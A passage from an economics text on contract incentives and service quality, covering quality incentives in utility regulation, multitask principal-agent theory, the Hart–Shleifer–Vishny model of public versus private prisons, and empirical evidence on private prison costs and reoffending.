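If the buyer can measure shading, it can charge the supplier for it. In the illustration with r = 1, a fixed price plus a charge of 1 per unit of shading would give the full surplus of 1.0. For each unit, the supplier would lose 1 in future business and 1 in charges, which together equal the harm to the buyer.

Regulators of electricity, gas and water companies similarly include explicit rewards and penalties for quality in many price-cap plans. They do so because, as Armstrong and Sappington explain, a company under a price cap pays the whole cost of better service but cannot raise its price to match what the service is worth to customers. Ovaere reports in *Cost-Efficiency and Quality Regulation of a Public Utility* (2017) that the number of European countries using both cost and quality incentives for electricity distributors rose from 3 in 1999 to 18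 in 2016. Most of these countries began with cost incentives and added quality incentives an average of 3.5 years later.

The schemes Ovaere analyses can be written as

Revenue = (1 − s)·C + s·C₀ + b·V·(q − q₀)

C is the actual cost and C₀ the cost target, as before. The last term is new. The regulator sets a quality target q₀, estimates that customers value each unit of quality at V, and pays the company a share b of that value for every unit above the target. The company bears a share s of the cost and receives b·V per unit, so it will keep improving quality until its share of the last unit's cost equals b·V, which happens when that unit costs V·b/s.

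If b equals s, the last unit of quality costs what it is worth to customers. Norway's regulator sets both at 0.6 for its electricity networks. Most of the other schemes on Ovaere's list have b equal to 1 and s below 1, often near 0.5. With s at 0.5, a company gains by spending up to two dollars on an improvement worth one dollar to customers, so Ovaere predicts too much quality. The Dutch electricity transmission company had s at 1 and b at 0, so it kept all its savings and earned nothing for reliability.

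In Great Britain the regulator valued each megawatt-hour that the transmission networks failed to deliver at £16,000. The company for England and Wales had a target of 316 undelivered megawatt-hours a year. It recorded 135, 9 and 4 in three successive years and earned £12.8 million in rewards. Results so far below the target may mean that the incentive worked well, but they also suggest that the target was easy.

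Stronger cost incentives do not always reduce quality, even without such rewards. Managers who work harder may find cheaper ways to provide good service, for example by maintaining pipes before they leak. For this reason, the effect of the cost incentive on quality is ambiguous in the general version of Ovaere's model. It becomes negative only under further assumptions, which Ovaere considers reasonable. Ovaere also cites an earlier model by Kidokoro in which a price cap lowers the quality that comes from investment but raises the quality that comes from effort.

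The record of American telephone companies is similarly mixed. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) compared forms of regulation between 1991 and 2002. Where regulators used price caps or let companies keep part of their extra earnings, companies installed new lines faster, received fewer reports of trouble and had more satisfied customers. But they kept fewer installation appointments and took longer to fix reported problems. These are associations, and they cover only qualities that regulators could see in the statistics, so they provide little evidence about qualities that nobody recorded.

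### Tasks that compete for attention

Laffont and Tirole's supplier skimps on quality because it costs money. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the same conflict can arise when quality requires only attention. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well to teach the basic skills on the test.

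In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. The school can measure only the results of t₁, and it pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit. One more unit of t₁ is worth B₁ to the school, and one more unit of t₂ is worth B₂. Let k be the amount by which t₂ falls when the bonus draws out one more unit of t₁. If the test is accurate, the best bonus is

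α = B₁ − k·B₂

The school should pay the teacher what the extra basic skills are worth, minus the value of the thinking skills they displace. If scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If the tasks do not interfere, k is zero and the best bonus is 10. If each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking skills, k is 0.5 and the best bonus is 6. The best bonus falls to zero when k is 1.25. Above that, the formula gives a negative bonus, meaning that the school should pay less for better scores. A teacher could let scores fall in response to such a penalty without giving anything up, so the school may do best to pay no bonus, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

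Holmstrom and Milgrom use the term "fixed wage" for the teacher's salary without a bonus. Despite the name, it is closer to a cost-plus contract than to a fixed-price one, because it doesn't reward the worker for the measured result.

"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) derives its starkest result from an example about home remodelling. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. The paper assumes that the contractor enjoys working up to a point and finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Without a bonus, the contractor will still work those hours and doesn't care how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the contractor to spend every hour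 on speed, which makes the job worthless. A fixed wage is therefore best even if the contractor does not mind risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward timely completion, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality, and a bonus for speed does less damage to that quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would nullify any clause about the completion date.

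The result depends on two strong assumptions. People must be willing to do a reasonable amount of unmeasured work without a bonus, which is plausible for many teachers but less so for a supplier interested only in profit. The tasks must also compete so closely for effort that even the smallest bonus for one moves all the effort to it. If they compete less closely, the formula for the teacher's bonus applies, and it usually gives a weaker bonus rather than none.

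Twenty-five years later, Holmström concluded in his lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. He cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. The 1991 paper describes a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test. In both cases, people went further than shading and faked the measured result itself.

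### When a strong incentive does no harm

If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, k is negative. With B₁ at 10, B₂ at 8 and k at −0.5, the best bonus rises to 14, more than the basic skills alone are worth, because rewarding them also improves the thinking skills. In *Multitasking, Quality and Pay for Performance*, Kaarbøe and Siciliani (2008) studied health services with one quality that the purchaser can verify and one that it cannot. They also found that how strongly to reward the verifiable quality depends on how the two interact. This interaction can raise the best reward in one job and lower it in another, and a buyer cannot tell which from the contract.

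A strong incentive is also safer if the agent benefits from the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who both produces goods and looks after a valuable asset, such as a machine or a shop's good name. Output is easy to measure, but changes in the asset's value are not. If the employer owns the asset, a bonus for output leads the worker to neglect it, so a fixed wage is best. If the worker owns the asset, they may look after it too carefully and produce too little, so the contract should reward output strongly. Ownership also exposes the worker to swings in the asset's value, so it suits people who can bear that risk.

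Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 percent of their sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. The two kinds of restaurant were otherwise very similar, but the people who ran them may have differed, since someone who buys a franchise has probably chosen to take a risk that a salaried manager has not.

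Evidence from manufacturers of electronic components also supports the model. Many of them used their own employees to sell in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor of which they used was how hard it was to measure an individual salesperson's sales. Where sales were hard to measure, manufacturers tended to use employees.

When neither condition holds, the buyer may be able to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two equally able workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. The employer can then tie the first worker's pay closely to results without drawing effort away from the harder-to-measure tasks, because that worker has none. A school could have different teachers teach basic skills and higher-order thinking. A roofing firm cannot separate its work as neatly, because the same crew lays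 the membrane and saves money on it.

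## The Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model: who may approve a cost cut

In their 1997 model of public and private prisons, Hart and colleagues rule out cost sharing, so the government cannot adjust s. It can only choose whether the prison's manager is an employee, who needs permission to change how the prison runs, or a contractor, who does not.

### Two kinds of innovation

The government and a manager first sign a long-term contract for a *basic good*, such as a prison with a given number of beds and meals, at a price P₀. This price is the contractor's price if the prison is private and the manager's wage if it is public. After that, each side depends on the other, because the government has no other prison to use and the prison has no other customer.

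The manager then spends time looking for two kinds of innovation. A *cost innovation*, such as a way to manage with fewer or cheaper guards, lowers running costs by c(e) but also lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to society. A *quality innovation*, such as a better rehabilitation programme, is worth v(i) after deducting any extra running costs (Hart and colleagues write β instead of v). The manager's effort on the two is e and i, both in dollars. If the basic good brings a benefit of B₀ and costs C₀ to run, then:

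Benefit to society = B₀ − b(e) + v(i)

Manager's total cost = C₀ − c(e) + e + i

Neither innovation breaches the contract, which is too vague to rule either out. The effort and its results are observable but not verifiable, so the contract cannot reward or punish them.

The model also assumes that the damage from a cost innovation never outweighs the savings. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that in reality it can, for example when a contractor fails to train its guards. Under their assumption, society gains from every cost innovation once somebody has found it. Private prisons are a problem in this model because their managers put too much effort into finding such innovations.

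### How the two sides share the gains

Suppose the manager finds a change that saves $1 million and does $400,000 of damage to quality. A private manager makes the change without asking the government and keeps the whole million, while the government bears the damage. A public manager needs the government's approval, so the two sides have to reach a new agreement. Hart and colleagues assume that they split the gain from any such agreement equally. The net gain here is $600,000, so the public manager receives $300,000.

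That is the most a public manager can get, because the government may not need the person who had the idea. Part of the idea will have become known inside the organisation, and the government can hire someone else to carry out that part. Let κ be the share of the gain that the government cannot obtain without the original manager. (Hart and colleagues call this share λ, the letter that Laffont and Tirole use for the social cost of public funds.) If κ is 0.5, the government can secure $300,000 without the manager and has to bargain only over the other $300,000, of which the manager gets half, or $150,000.

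Even a private manager has to bargain with the government to be paid for a quality innovation. If the innovation is worth $1 million, the private manager receives $500,000. A public manager receives the same amount if nobody else could carry out the innovation, and $250,000 if κ is 0.5.

After bargaining, the managers' payoffs are:

Private manager = P₀ − C₀ + c(e) + ½·v(i) − e − i

Public manager = P₀ − C₀ + (κ/2)·[c(e) − b(e) + v(i)] − e − i

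The damage b(e) does not appear in the private manager's payoff. The price P₀ appears in both sides' payoffs, but they agree on it before the manager chooses any effort, so it divides the surplus without affecting the manager's effort.

### How much effort each manager makes

Each manager keeps working until one more dollar of effort brings in just one dollar. A planner who could order the right effort would stop when it brought society one dollar. The conditions are:

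| Arrangement | Effort to cut costs | Effort to improve quality |
|---|---|---|
| First best | c'(e) − b'(e) = 1 | v'(i) = 1 |
| Private ownership | c'(e) = 1 | ½·v'(i) = 1 |
| Public ownership | (κ/2)·[c'(e) − b'(e)] = 1 | (κ/2)·v'(i) = 1 |

The first two of the paper's five propositions follow directly. According to Proposition 1, a private manager works too hard at cutting costs, because the damage falls on someone else, and not hard enough at improving quality, because half the benefit goes to the government. According to Proposition 2, a public manager does too little of both. This manager takes the damage into account but receives at most half of any net gain. The public manager also puts less effort into improving quality than the private manager does, unless κ is 1, when they put in the same effort.

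The public manager's incentive is weak because the manager bears the whole burden of the effort but receives only part of the reward. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize, presents a simplified version of the model in which there are only cost innovations and effort is no burden. A public manager who receives half the net gain then chooses the right amount of cost cutting, because the amount that maximises the whole gain also maximises half of it. Public ownership has no disadvantage in that version, so the version cannot explain why a government would ever privatise.

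### An example

The following functions are invented, with all amounts in millions of dollars:

c(e) = 2√e, b(e) = δ·c(e), v(i) = 2√i

Here δ is the damage to quality per dollar saved. Hart and colleagues assume that b is convex, so each further unit of cost-cutting effort does at least as much damage as the one before. In this example the damage instead levels off along with the savings. The net gain, (1 − δ)·c(e), still grows more slowly as effort rises, so the best level of effort remains unique.

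The private manager chooses e = 1 and i = 0.25 whatever the value of δ. The public manager chooses √e = κ(1 − δ)/2 and √i = κ/2. Leaving out the value of the basic good, which is the same throughout, the surplus for society is:

First best: 1 + (1 − δ)²

Private ownership: 1.75 − 2δ

Public ownership: (κ − κ²/4)·[1 + (1 − δ)²]

If the public manager is irreplaceable (κ = 1), public ownership is better when δ is above 1/3. If κ is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.63. The results for two values of δ are:

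| δ | Arrangement | Cost saving | Damage to quality | Quality innovation | Net change in quality | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | First best | 1.60 | 0.32 | 2.00 | +1.68 | 1.64 |
| 0.2 | Private | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.60 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | Public, κ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.00 | +0.84 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | Public, κ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.50 | +0.42 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | First best | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | +1.50 | 1.25 |
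| 0.5 | Private | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Public, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | Public, κ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 | +0.38 | 0.55 |

At δ = 0.5, the private manager saves 2 but does damage worth 1. The remaining gain of 1 only covers the effort of finding the savings, so society gains nothing from the cost cutting. Private ownership is still better than public ownership when κ = 0.5, because the replaceable public manager does so little to improve quality.

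### When each arrangement is better

Propositions 3 and 4 give conditions under which one arrangement is certain to be better. Private ownership is better if cost cutting does little damage, because its strong incentives are then useful for both kinds of innovation. It is also better if there is little scope for cutting costs and the public manager is replaceable, because the private manager then has few chances to do harm and still tries harder than the public manager to improve quality.

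Public ownership is certain to be better only if the damage cancels nearly all of the saving and either the public manager is close to irreplaceable or quality innovations matter little. In the example with κ at 0.5, removing quality innovations lowers the threshold δ above which public ownership is better, from 0.63 to 0.43. Doubling their value, so that v(i) = 4√i, makes private ownership better at every δ up to and including 1, where the damage cancels the entire saving.

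Hart and colleagues apply these conditions to several services. They favour private refuse collection because a collector that hires poor workers or neglects its trucks does little damage. They also favour private weapons makers, because innovation is very important and the government can limit the damage from cost cuts by specifying how a weapon must perform. For prisons, their impression is that the damage may be about as large as the savings and that there is little scope for quality innovation, which points to public ownership.

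If a government handed its diplomacy to a company, it would have to renegotiate the contract whenever its foreign policy changed, and the company could charge heavily each time. The company could in theory pay for this privilege in advance, but it may not have enough money. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it could act against a private army only after a clear breach of contract, when it might be too late.

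### Why the model is not about fixed-price and cost-plus contracts

The private contractors in the paper can fairly be described as working for a fixed price, but the public agencies are not on cost-plus, because a model with unverifiable costs cannot include a cost-plus contract.

Both managers in the model receive the fixed sum P₀ and bear the running costs themselves. This is an odd description of public employment, since a real prison warden does not pay the guards out of a salary. But it means that both managers would gain from cutting costs, although only the private manager is free to do so.

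Hart and colleagues state the limitation in discussing American hospitals. Private hospitals used to receive cost-plus payments, which the model cannot accommodate and which proved extremely expensive. Fixed fees, which are much closer to the contract in the model, later replaced them. Hart and colleagues are not surprised that these fees led to more concern about quality.

Comparing public and private prisons therefore does not test what happens when s rises. A private operator on cost-plus would keep control but have no financial reason to cut quality. The 1997 model does not cover that case, or the case of a public agency whose staff share in any savings under a verifiable formula.

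### Why private quality can be higher

Under Proposition 5, running costs are always lower under private ownership because the private manager puts more effort into cutting them. Quality can be higher or lower, because the extra cost-cutting does more damage to quality but, if κ is below 1, the private manager also tries harder to improve the service.

In the example with κ at 0.5, quality is higher under private ownership if δ is below about 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.63, quality is higher under public ownership, but private ownership still gives the larger surplus because its cost savings outweigh the loss of quality. Worse quality in a private prison therefore would not by itself show that the government should have kept the prison public. With κ at 1, public and private managers make the same effort to improve quality, so quality is lower under private ownership for any δ above zero.

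In Laffont and Tirole's account of experience goods, a stronger incentive reduces both cost and quality, so this ambiguity does not arise. Hart and colleagues note that their own model would give the same trade-off without the quality innovation. They included it to explain what they saw as the basic facts, that private contractors are typically cheaper but not consistently better or worse. They also suggest that private provision arguably brings both lower costs and higher quality in most cases. The model allows for that outcome, but how common it is depends on b, v and κ, which the paper does not measure.

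An earlier version of the paper treated the two kinds of effort as competing for the manager's time, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. Hart and colleagues dropped this assumption because the simpler version gave clearer results. Restoring it would make a private manager's enthusiasm for cutting costs more harmful, because time spent cutting costs would leave less for improving quality.

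### Building and running under one contract

Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, used a similar model to study public-private partnerships, in which a single company builds and runs a facility. In this version, all provision is private, and the government chooses whether to cover building and operation in one contract or two.

The builder can make two kinds of investment that the contract does not specify. One makes the building more pleasant and cheaper to run. The other cuts running costs, but the loss of quality outweighs the savings. Hart's example of the second is an electric fence, which lets a prison employ fewer guards but may not be what the government wanted.

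A company that only builds the prison makes neither investment, because someone else will pay to run it. If the company will also run the prison, it puts up the fence and invests more in a good building, though still too little in the building because it ignores the benefit to the inmates and the public.

Hart concludes that separate contracts are better when the building is easy to specify but the service is not, and he tentatively places prisons and schools in this group. A combined contract is better when the government can measure the service well but cannot easily describe the building, as may be true of hospitals. The builder behaves differently under a combined contract because it bears all of the later running costs instead of none, and ownership plays no part in the result.

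### Competition

Hart and colleagues treat privatisation and competition separately, though supporters of privatisation often expect it to bring competition. Public agencies can compete with one another, and a private company can be a monopoly. The basic model has no competition once the two sides have signed the contract.

Adding competition can change the result. Suppose customers buy directly from private suppliers, can judge quality, and can choose among many suppliers at every level of quality. A supplier that saves money by lowering quality must then accept a lower price, and one that improves its service can charge more. The supplier's gain from innovation is c(e) − b(e) + v(i), which equals the gain to society, so private supply achieves the first best.

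Competition can protect quality even when customers do not pay the price themselves. If the government gives parents vouchers, schools cannot compete on price, but they can still lose pupils by cutting quality. Hart and colleagues consider the case for vouchers very strong, although critics fear that private schools would select the best pupils and avoid those who are expensive to teach. Competition protects quality less in health care, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has withheld treatment to save money.

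Prisons are harder still. Inmates could choose where to serve their sentences, but prisons might then compete for them by tolerating gangs and drugs or making escape easy. Judges could choose instead and send more inmates to better prisons, but some might prefer a harsh prison as a stiffer punishment, and contractors would cater to them too.

The government could also threaten to replace the contractor. Hart and colleagues doubt that this clearly favours private provision, because a government can also replace the managers of public facilities.

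### Corruption and patronage

So far, the government has acted in society's interest. Hart and colleagues then consider a politician who takes bribes. This politician decides whether to privatise the prison, and an honest official later negotiates the contract with whoever will run it.

A company that acquires the prison can expect half the total surplus from its negotiations with the politician. If many companies are interested and the politician can avoid competitive bidding, one of them will pay a bribe equal to that half. Nobody would pay to become the public warden, because the politician could appoint someone else before signing a contract. A corrupt politician therefore always privatises, even when public ownership would be better for society. This result depends on the warden's lack of job security. If wardens had secure and well-paid posts, a politician could sell those too.

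Patronage has the opposite effect. A politician who wants the support of a public-sector union may keep a service public to provide extra jobs or higher wages. The extra staff may even raise quality beyond the point where the improvement is worth its cost. Hart and colleagues suggest that this may have happened at European state airlines such as Air France and Lufthansa. If so, slightly worse service at a private airline would not be a sign of inefficiency.

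### Could a better contract make ownership irrelevant?

The argument depends on contracts being incomplete. Hart explains that if the only problems were hidden effort and private information, ownership would not matter, because the government could put everything it wanted into the initial contract and get the same result from a contractor as from an employee.

The main theoretical objection is that a contract might be able to use information that both sides have but a court lacks. In the prison model, the government and the manager both know how much damage a cost cut has done. If a contract could give them a reason to report that damage truthfully, payment could depend on their reports. The contractor would then pay for the damage, receive the full value of any quality innovation, and put the right amount of effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. The government would have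 no need to own the prison.

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate how such a contract could work, using a mechanism of a type that Moore and Repullo devised in 1988. A seller has a good that is worth either 14 or 10. Buyer and seller both know which, but a court doesn't, and they want the buyer to pay the true value. The contract proceeds in steps:

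1. The buyer announces the value. If the announcement is 14, the buyer pays 14 and the matter ends.
2. If the buyer announces 10, the seller may accept that and receive 10, or may challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to an outsider and may then buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer accepts this offer, the challenge succeeds, and the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays the outsider 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

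Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer announces 10. After a challenge, the buyer gains 8 by buying at 6, while the coin toss is worth only 7, so the buyer accepts. The seller receives 15 instead of 10 and so gains by challenging. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, which is worse than the zero from telling the truth.

If the good is worth 10, buying it at 6 brings a gain of 4, while the coin toss is worth 5. The buyer would therefore refuse the offer, and a seller who had challenged would end up with 5 − 9 = −4, so the seller does not challenge an honest announcement. Nobody pays a fine in either case, because the threat of one is enough to deter both parties.

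Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, showed that, under conditions most models of incomplete contracts meet, parties can achieve whatever they could have achieved by describing everything beforehand. Their result answers a possible objection from defenders of incomplete contracts, that the parties to a prison contract cannot even describe in advance what they might later want to report. The contract refers only to what each possible outcome would be worth to the parties. When something happens, one side describes the actual options and their values, and the other may challenge a false description in return for a reward.

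This argument reveals a tension in models like that of Hart and colleagues. In their model, the manager decides how much effort to make by forecasting how it will affect costs, quality and later bargaining. Maskin and Tirole argue that someone who can do that can also forecast the payoffs that their own contract requires. They accept that the difficulty of writing contracts matters in practice, and they don't expect anyone to use their elaborate mechanism. But they object that the theory doesn't explain why rational people would settle for a contract that achieves less.

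### Renegotiation and doubt

One possible reason is that the parties may not carry out their own threats. In the example, if the buyer refuses the offer at 6, both fines, totaling 18, go to the outsider. Buyer and seller would rather cancel the contract and keep the money. If the good is worth 14 and they split the gain equally, each ends up with 7. The buyer now prefers to refuse the offer, and the seller would have done better to accept 10 without a challenge, so a buyer who foresees this can safely lie.

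Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register their contract publicly and agree that whichever one reveals a second contract will collect a large penalty from the other. They also show that a suitable contract can survive renegotiation if the parties dislike risk, because the fines can then be lotteries that hurt the payer without attracting the recipient. This second argument does not apply directly to the prison model, because both sides in it are neutral towards risk.

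Oliver Hart and John Moore answered the criticism in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), which offers a rigorous basis for incompleteness. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, they showed that in a sufficiently complex setting, Maskin and Tirole's contract no longer produces the best investments if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can make that commitment. Maskin and Tirole are right that the models assume, without explaining why, that they cannot. But a government and its prison operator deal with each other for years, and it is hard to imagine them letting a large fine go to an outsider when they could both gain by cancelling it.

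Aghion and colleagues found a second weakness, which does not involve renegotiation. Suppose the buyer and seller each have a very reliable but imperfect impression of the good's value, and the buyer's is much more reliable. If buyers always told the truth, a seller who believed the good was worth 14 and heard the buyer announce 10 would conclude that their own impression was probably wrong, and would not risk a challenge. A buyer who knows the good is worth 14 could then announce 10 without being challenged, so buyers would not always tell the truth. Even a tiny doubt is enough for the seller to trust the buyer's announcement over their own impression, so making the doubt smaller does not help.

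They also proved a more general result about mechanisms with several steps. In the example, the desired price rises from 10 to 14 when the good becomes more valuable, although the buyer likes paying 10 even better than before and the seller likes selling at 10 just as much. Whenever a mechanism is meant to produce outcomes that change in this way, some arbitrarily small doubt about the facts creates an additional equilibrium with the wrong outcome. In the example, the buyer might always announce 10 and the seller might never challenge it. Aghion and colleagues argue that ownership can help when the parties have different information, because an owner who can refuse to trade has an alternative to fall back on.

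*Robustness of Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that this result allows for too many kinds of doubt. People usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and the paper considers only doubts consistent with this. In laboratory experiments, however, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) found that people often failed to tell the truth under such mechanisms even when everyone knew exactly what the good was worth (*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*).

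The critics never disputed that ownership matters in practice. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, called the literature's findings about ownership valuable and objected only to their foundations. Tirole (1999) argued that the theory of complete contracts might be able to explain ownership too. The Academy considered the debate unsettled in 2016, but noted that real contracts do not contain the sophisticated mechanisms that would make ownership irrelevant. Hart has since worked on models with less rational parties, to which Maskin and Tirole's criticism does not apply. The contracts available to a government deciding who should run a prison leave a great deal open, even if ideally rational parties might have written more complete ones.

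## What happened in private prisons

Hart and colleagues applied their model to American prisons in 1997, when private companies held only about 3 percent of prisoners. Nobody had yet done a large study of cost or quality, so they relied on wage figures, accreditation rules and reports on a handful of prisons. Researchers have since followed thousands of prisoners through public and private facilities. The best of these studies measure reoffending and time served, because officials record both for every prisoner but record little about guards' judgment.

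### Cheaper guards

Hart and colleagues estimated that private prisons cost perhaps 10 percent less per prisoner than public ones. Public guards earned roughly 15 percent more than private guards, and labour made up two-thirds of the cost of imprisonment, so this difference could account for the whole saving. Private companies avoided the wage premium that public unions had won, which need not affect prisoners. But they also hired less capable guards, and that can affect prisoners.

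The accreditation standards did little to prevent this. To earn accreditation, a prison had to meet every mandatory standard and 90 percent of the others, and only a small share of public or private prisons had done so. The staffing standards, which were not mandatory, called for a procedure to work out how many staff a prison needed and for a vacancy rate below 10 percent. The Nashville contract went a little further, requiring that during the first year a quarter of the security staff have at least a year's experience in corrections.

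In 1995 the state of Tennessee compared a private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 in the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state still rated all three prisons highly. It gave the injury figures little weight because the prisons may have reported incidents differently. For example, one prison might record every bruise while another records only broken bones. Reporting practices would have to differ enormously to explain a gap of four to ten times, but a comparison of three prisons cannot rule that out.

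### Shading and breach at Elizabeth

A riot on June 18, 1995 drew attention to a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which a company called Esmor ran for the Immigration and Naturalization Service. The centre held foreigners caught trying to enter the country through Kennedy and Newark airports. Esmor had won the contract by significantly underbidding a competitor, partly because it planned to pay lower wages.

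The contract specified what types of workers Esmor should hire, but the company shaded by hiring people who met the terms but had previously guarded goods in warehouses. Esmor also breached the contract by giving its guards less training than it required. The centre was badly understaffed, and investigators implicated guards in the physical abuse of detainees. When the riot began, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

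The immigration service could have dealt with the missing training by enforcing its contract. Esmor made this harder by telling its guards not to share information with the government officials on site, and it encouraged the service to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre months earlier. Hart and colleagues add that the service did not do all it could. The case supports their model only in part, because the contractor in the model cuts costs without breaking its contract.

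Esmor's shares quickly fell from $20 to $7 after news of the riot, according to Volokh (2002), a legal scholar's review of the case for private prisons. A company that expects such a loss has a reason to maintain quality even where the contract doesn't specify it. But investors are unlikely to hear about poorly trained guards in a prison where nothing dramatic happens.

### How large the saving is

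Later estimates of the saving vary widely, even for the same prison. *Prison Accountability and Performance Measures* (Volokh 2014) compares two studies of a privately run federal prison at Taft, California. Both measured its costs for 1999 to 2002 against those of the same three public prisons. The average saving across those years and prisons was about 3 percent in one study and 15 percent in the other.

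Taft held about 300 more prisoners than each of the public prisons, so it could spread its fixed costs over more people. Only the study with the lower estimate adjusted for this. A larger public prison would have had the same advantage, so that part of the saving did not come from private management. The two studies also treated overhead very differently.

Contract terms can make a private prison look cheaper than it is. In one survey, half the contracts excluded prisoners with special medical needs. A 2007 contract in Tennessee capped the company's hospital costs at $4,000 per admission. The state still pays for these prisoners, but from another budget.

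Other omissions make public prisons look cheaper than they are. Their budgets often exclude medical care, legal work and employee benefits that other government agencies pay for. Volokh suspects that comparisons leave out more of the public sector's costs than of the private sector's.

### The case for private operation

Volokh's 2002 review was cautiously favourable to private prisons. The most rigorous studies available had found clear cost savings, and none had found lower average quality in private prisons. In most of the studies, private prisons did better on most indicators. Taft later had a lower assault rate per prisoner than the average of its comparison prisons, though it was within their range.

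A government can also hold a contractor to account in ways that are difficult with its own staff, by canceling the contract or awarding the next one to a rival. After a riot at a private prison in Kentucky in 2001, the company fired the warden and the warden's top assistant within two weeks. The Supreme Court has also denied private guards the qualified immunity that protects public guards from many civil rights suits, which gives private prisons another reason to prevent abuse.

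Experience in England and Wales is also fairly encouraging. *Can Imprisonment be Cheaper?* (Kantorowicz, 2014) reports that most studies there found lower costs in private prisons. Some found services at least as good as in public prisons, although security seemed better in the public ones. British contracts set clearer and more measurable targets than American contracts, and the government can withhold part of the fee when a company misses them.

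By 2014 Volokh was more cautious, concluding that decades of research had found no strong advantage in quality for either sector. Many studies relied on staff surveys or audits of procedure, and many compared prisons with different kinds of inmates. Arizona's prison department, for example, tried not to send people with serious medical or psychiatric problems to a private prison that researchers later compared with public ones. The evidence makes it unlikely that private operation always ruins a prison, but studies this weak could easily miss a moderate decline in quality.

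### Young offenders in Florida

*The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities* (Bayer and Pozen, 2005) used much better data. Florida recorded new offences by every young person it released. For-profit companies, nonprofit organisations, the state and county sheriffs all ran facilities there, though the sheriffs mostly ran boot camps. Bayer and Pozen studied 5,322 people aged 17 or younger who left moderate- and high-risk facilities between July 1997 and June 1999. They counted new adjudications, the juvenile equivalent of convictions, within a year of release.

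| Operator | Facilities | People released | New adjudication within a year | Difference from for-profit after adjustment | Cost per release compared with for-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 17 | 1,028 | 57.3% | – | – |
| Nonprofit | 64 | 2,667 | 49.4% | 6.0 points lower | $6,123 higher |
| State | 21 | 996 | 51.0% | 5.3 points lower | $11,563 higher |
| County | 9 | 631 | 48.5% | 7.1 points lower | $2,760 higher (not statistically significant) |

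The adjusted figures control for age, sex, race, criminal record, home neighbourhood and the court that handled the case, among other things. For-profit facilities received people with longer records, but the adjustment removed only about a fifth of the raw gap. Officials may still have sent these facilities harder cases for reasons not recorded in the data. Bayer and Pozen think this is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

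For-profit and nonprofit operators are both private and have similar freedom to run a facility as they choose, but a nonprofit has no owners who can keep the savings. The difference in reoffending between their facilities therefore suggests that control alone does not lead an operator to neglect rehabilitation, and that who keeps the savings also matters. For-profit facilities were also about twice as large on average and ran different programmes. When Bayer and Pozen also adjusted for size and programme, the gap in new adjudications was 5.6 points but less certain statistically, while the gap in new criminal charges remained clear at 6.2 points.

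For-profit facilities were cheaper but may not have saved money in the long run. Over five years, a person released from a nonprofit facility would spend an estimated 58 fewer days in custody than a similar person released from a for-profit one. The nonprofit facility's extra $6,123 is therefore worth paying if avoiding a day in custody is worth at least $105, and custody alone cost the state $124 a day. The margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but the calculation leaves out the harm to victims of the additional crimes. State-run facilities would be worth their higher cost only if avoiding a day in custody were worth at least $266, so that comparison depends on how much one values preventing the crimes themselves.

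### What a daily fee rewards

By 2012 private prisons held about 128,300 people, roughly 7 percent of American prisoners. Companies had a much larger role in immigration detention, where they ran 73 percent of centres in 2016. American governments typically pay a prison company a fixed fee per prisoner per day. As under any fixed price, s is 1, but the company also earns more the longer a prisoner stays, provided the fee exceeds the cost of holding that prisoner another day.

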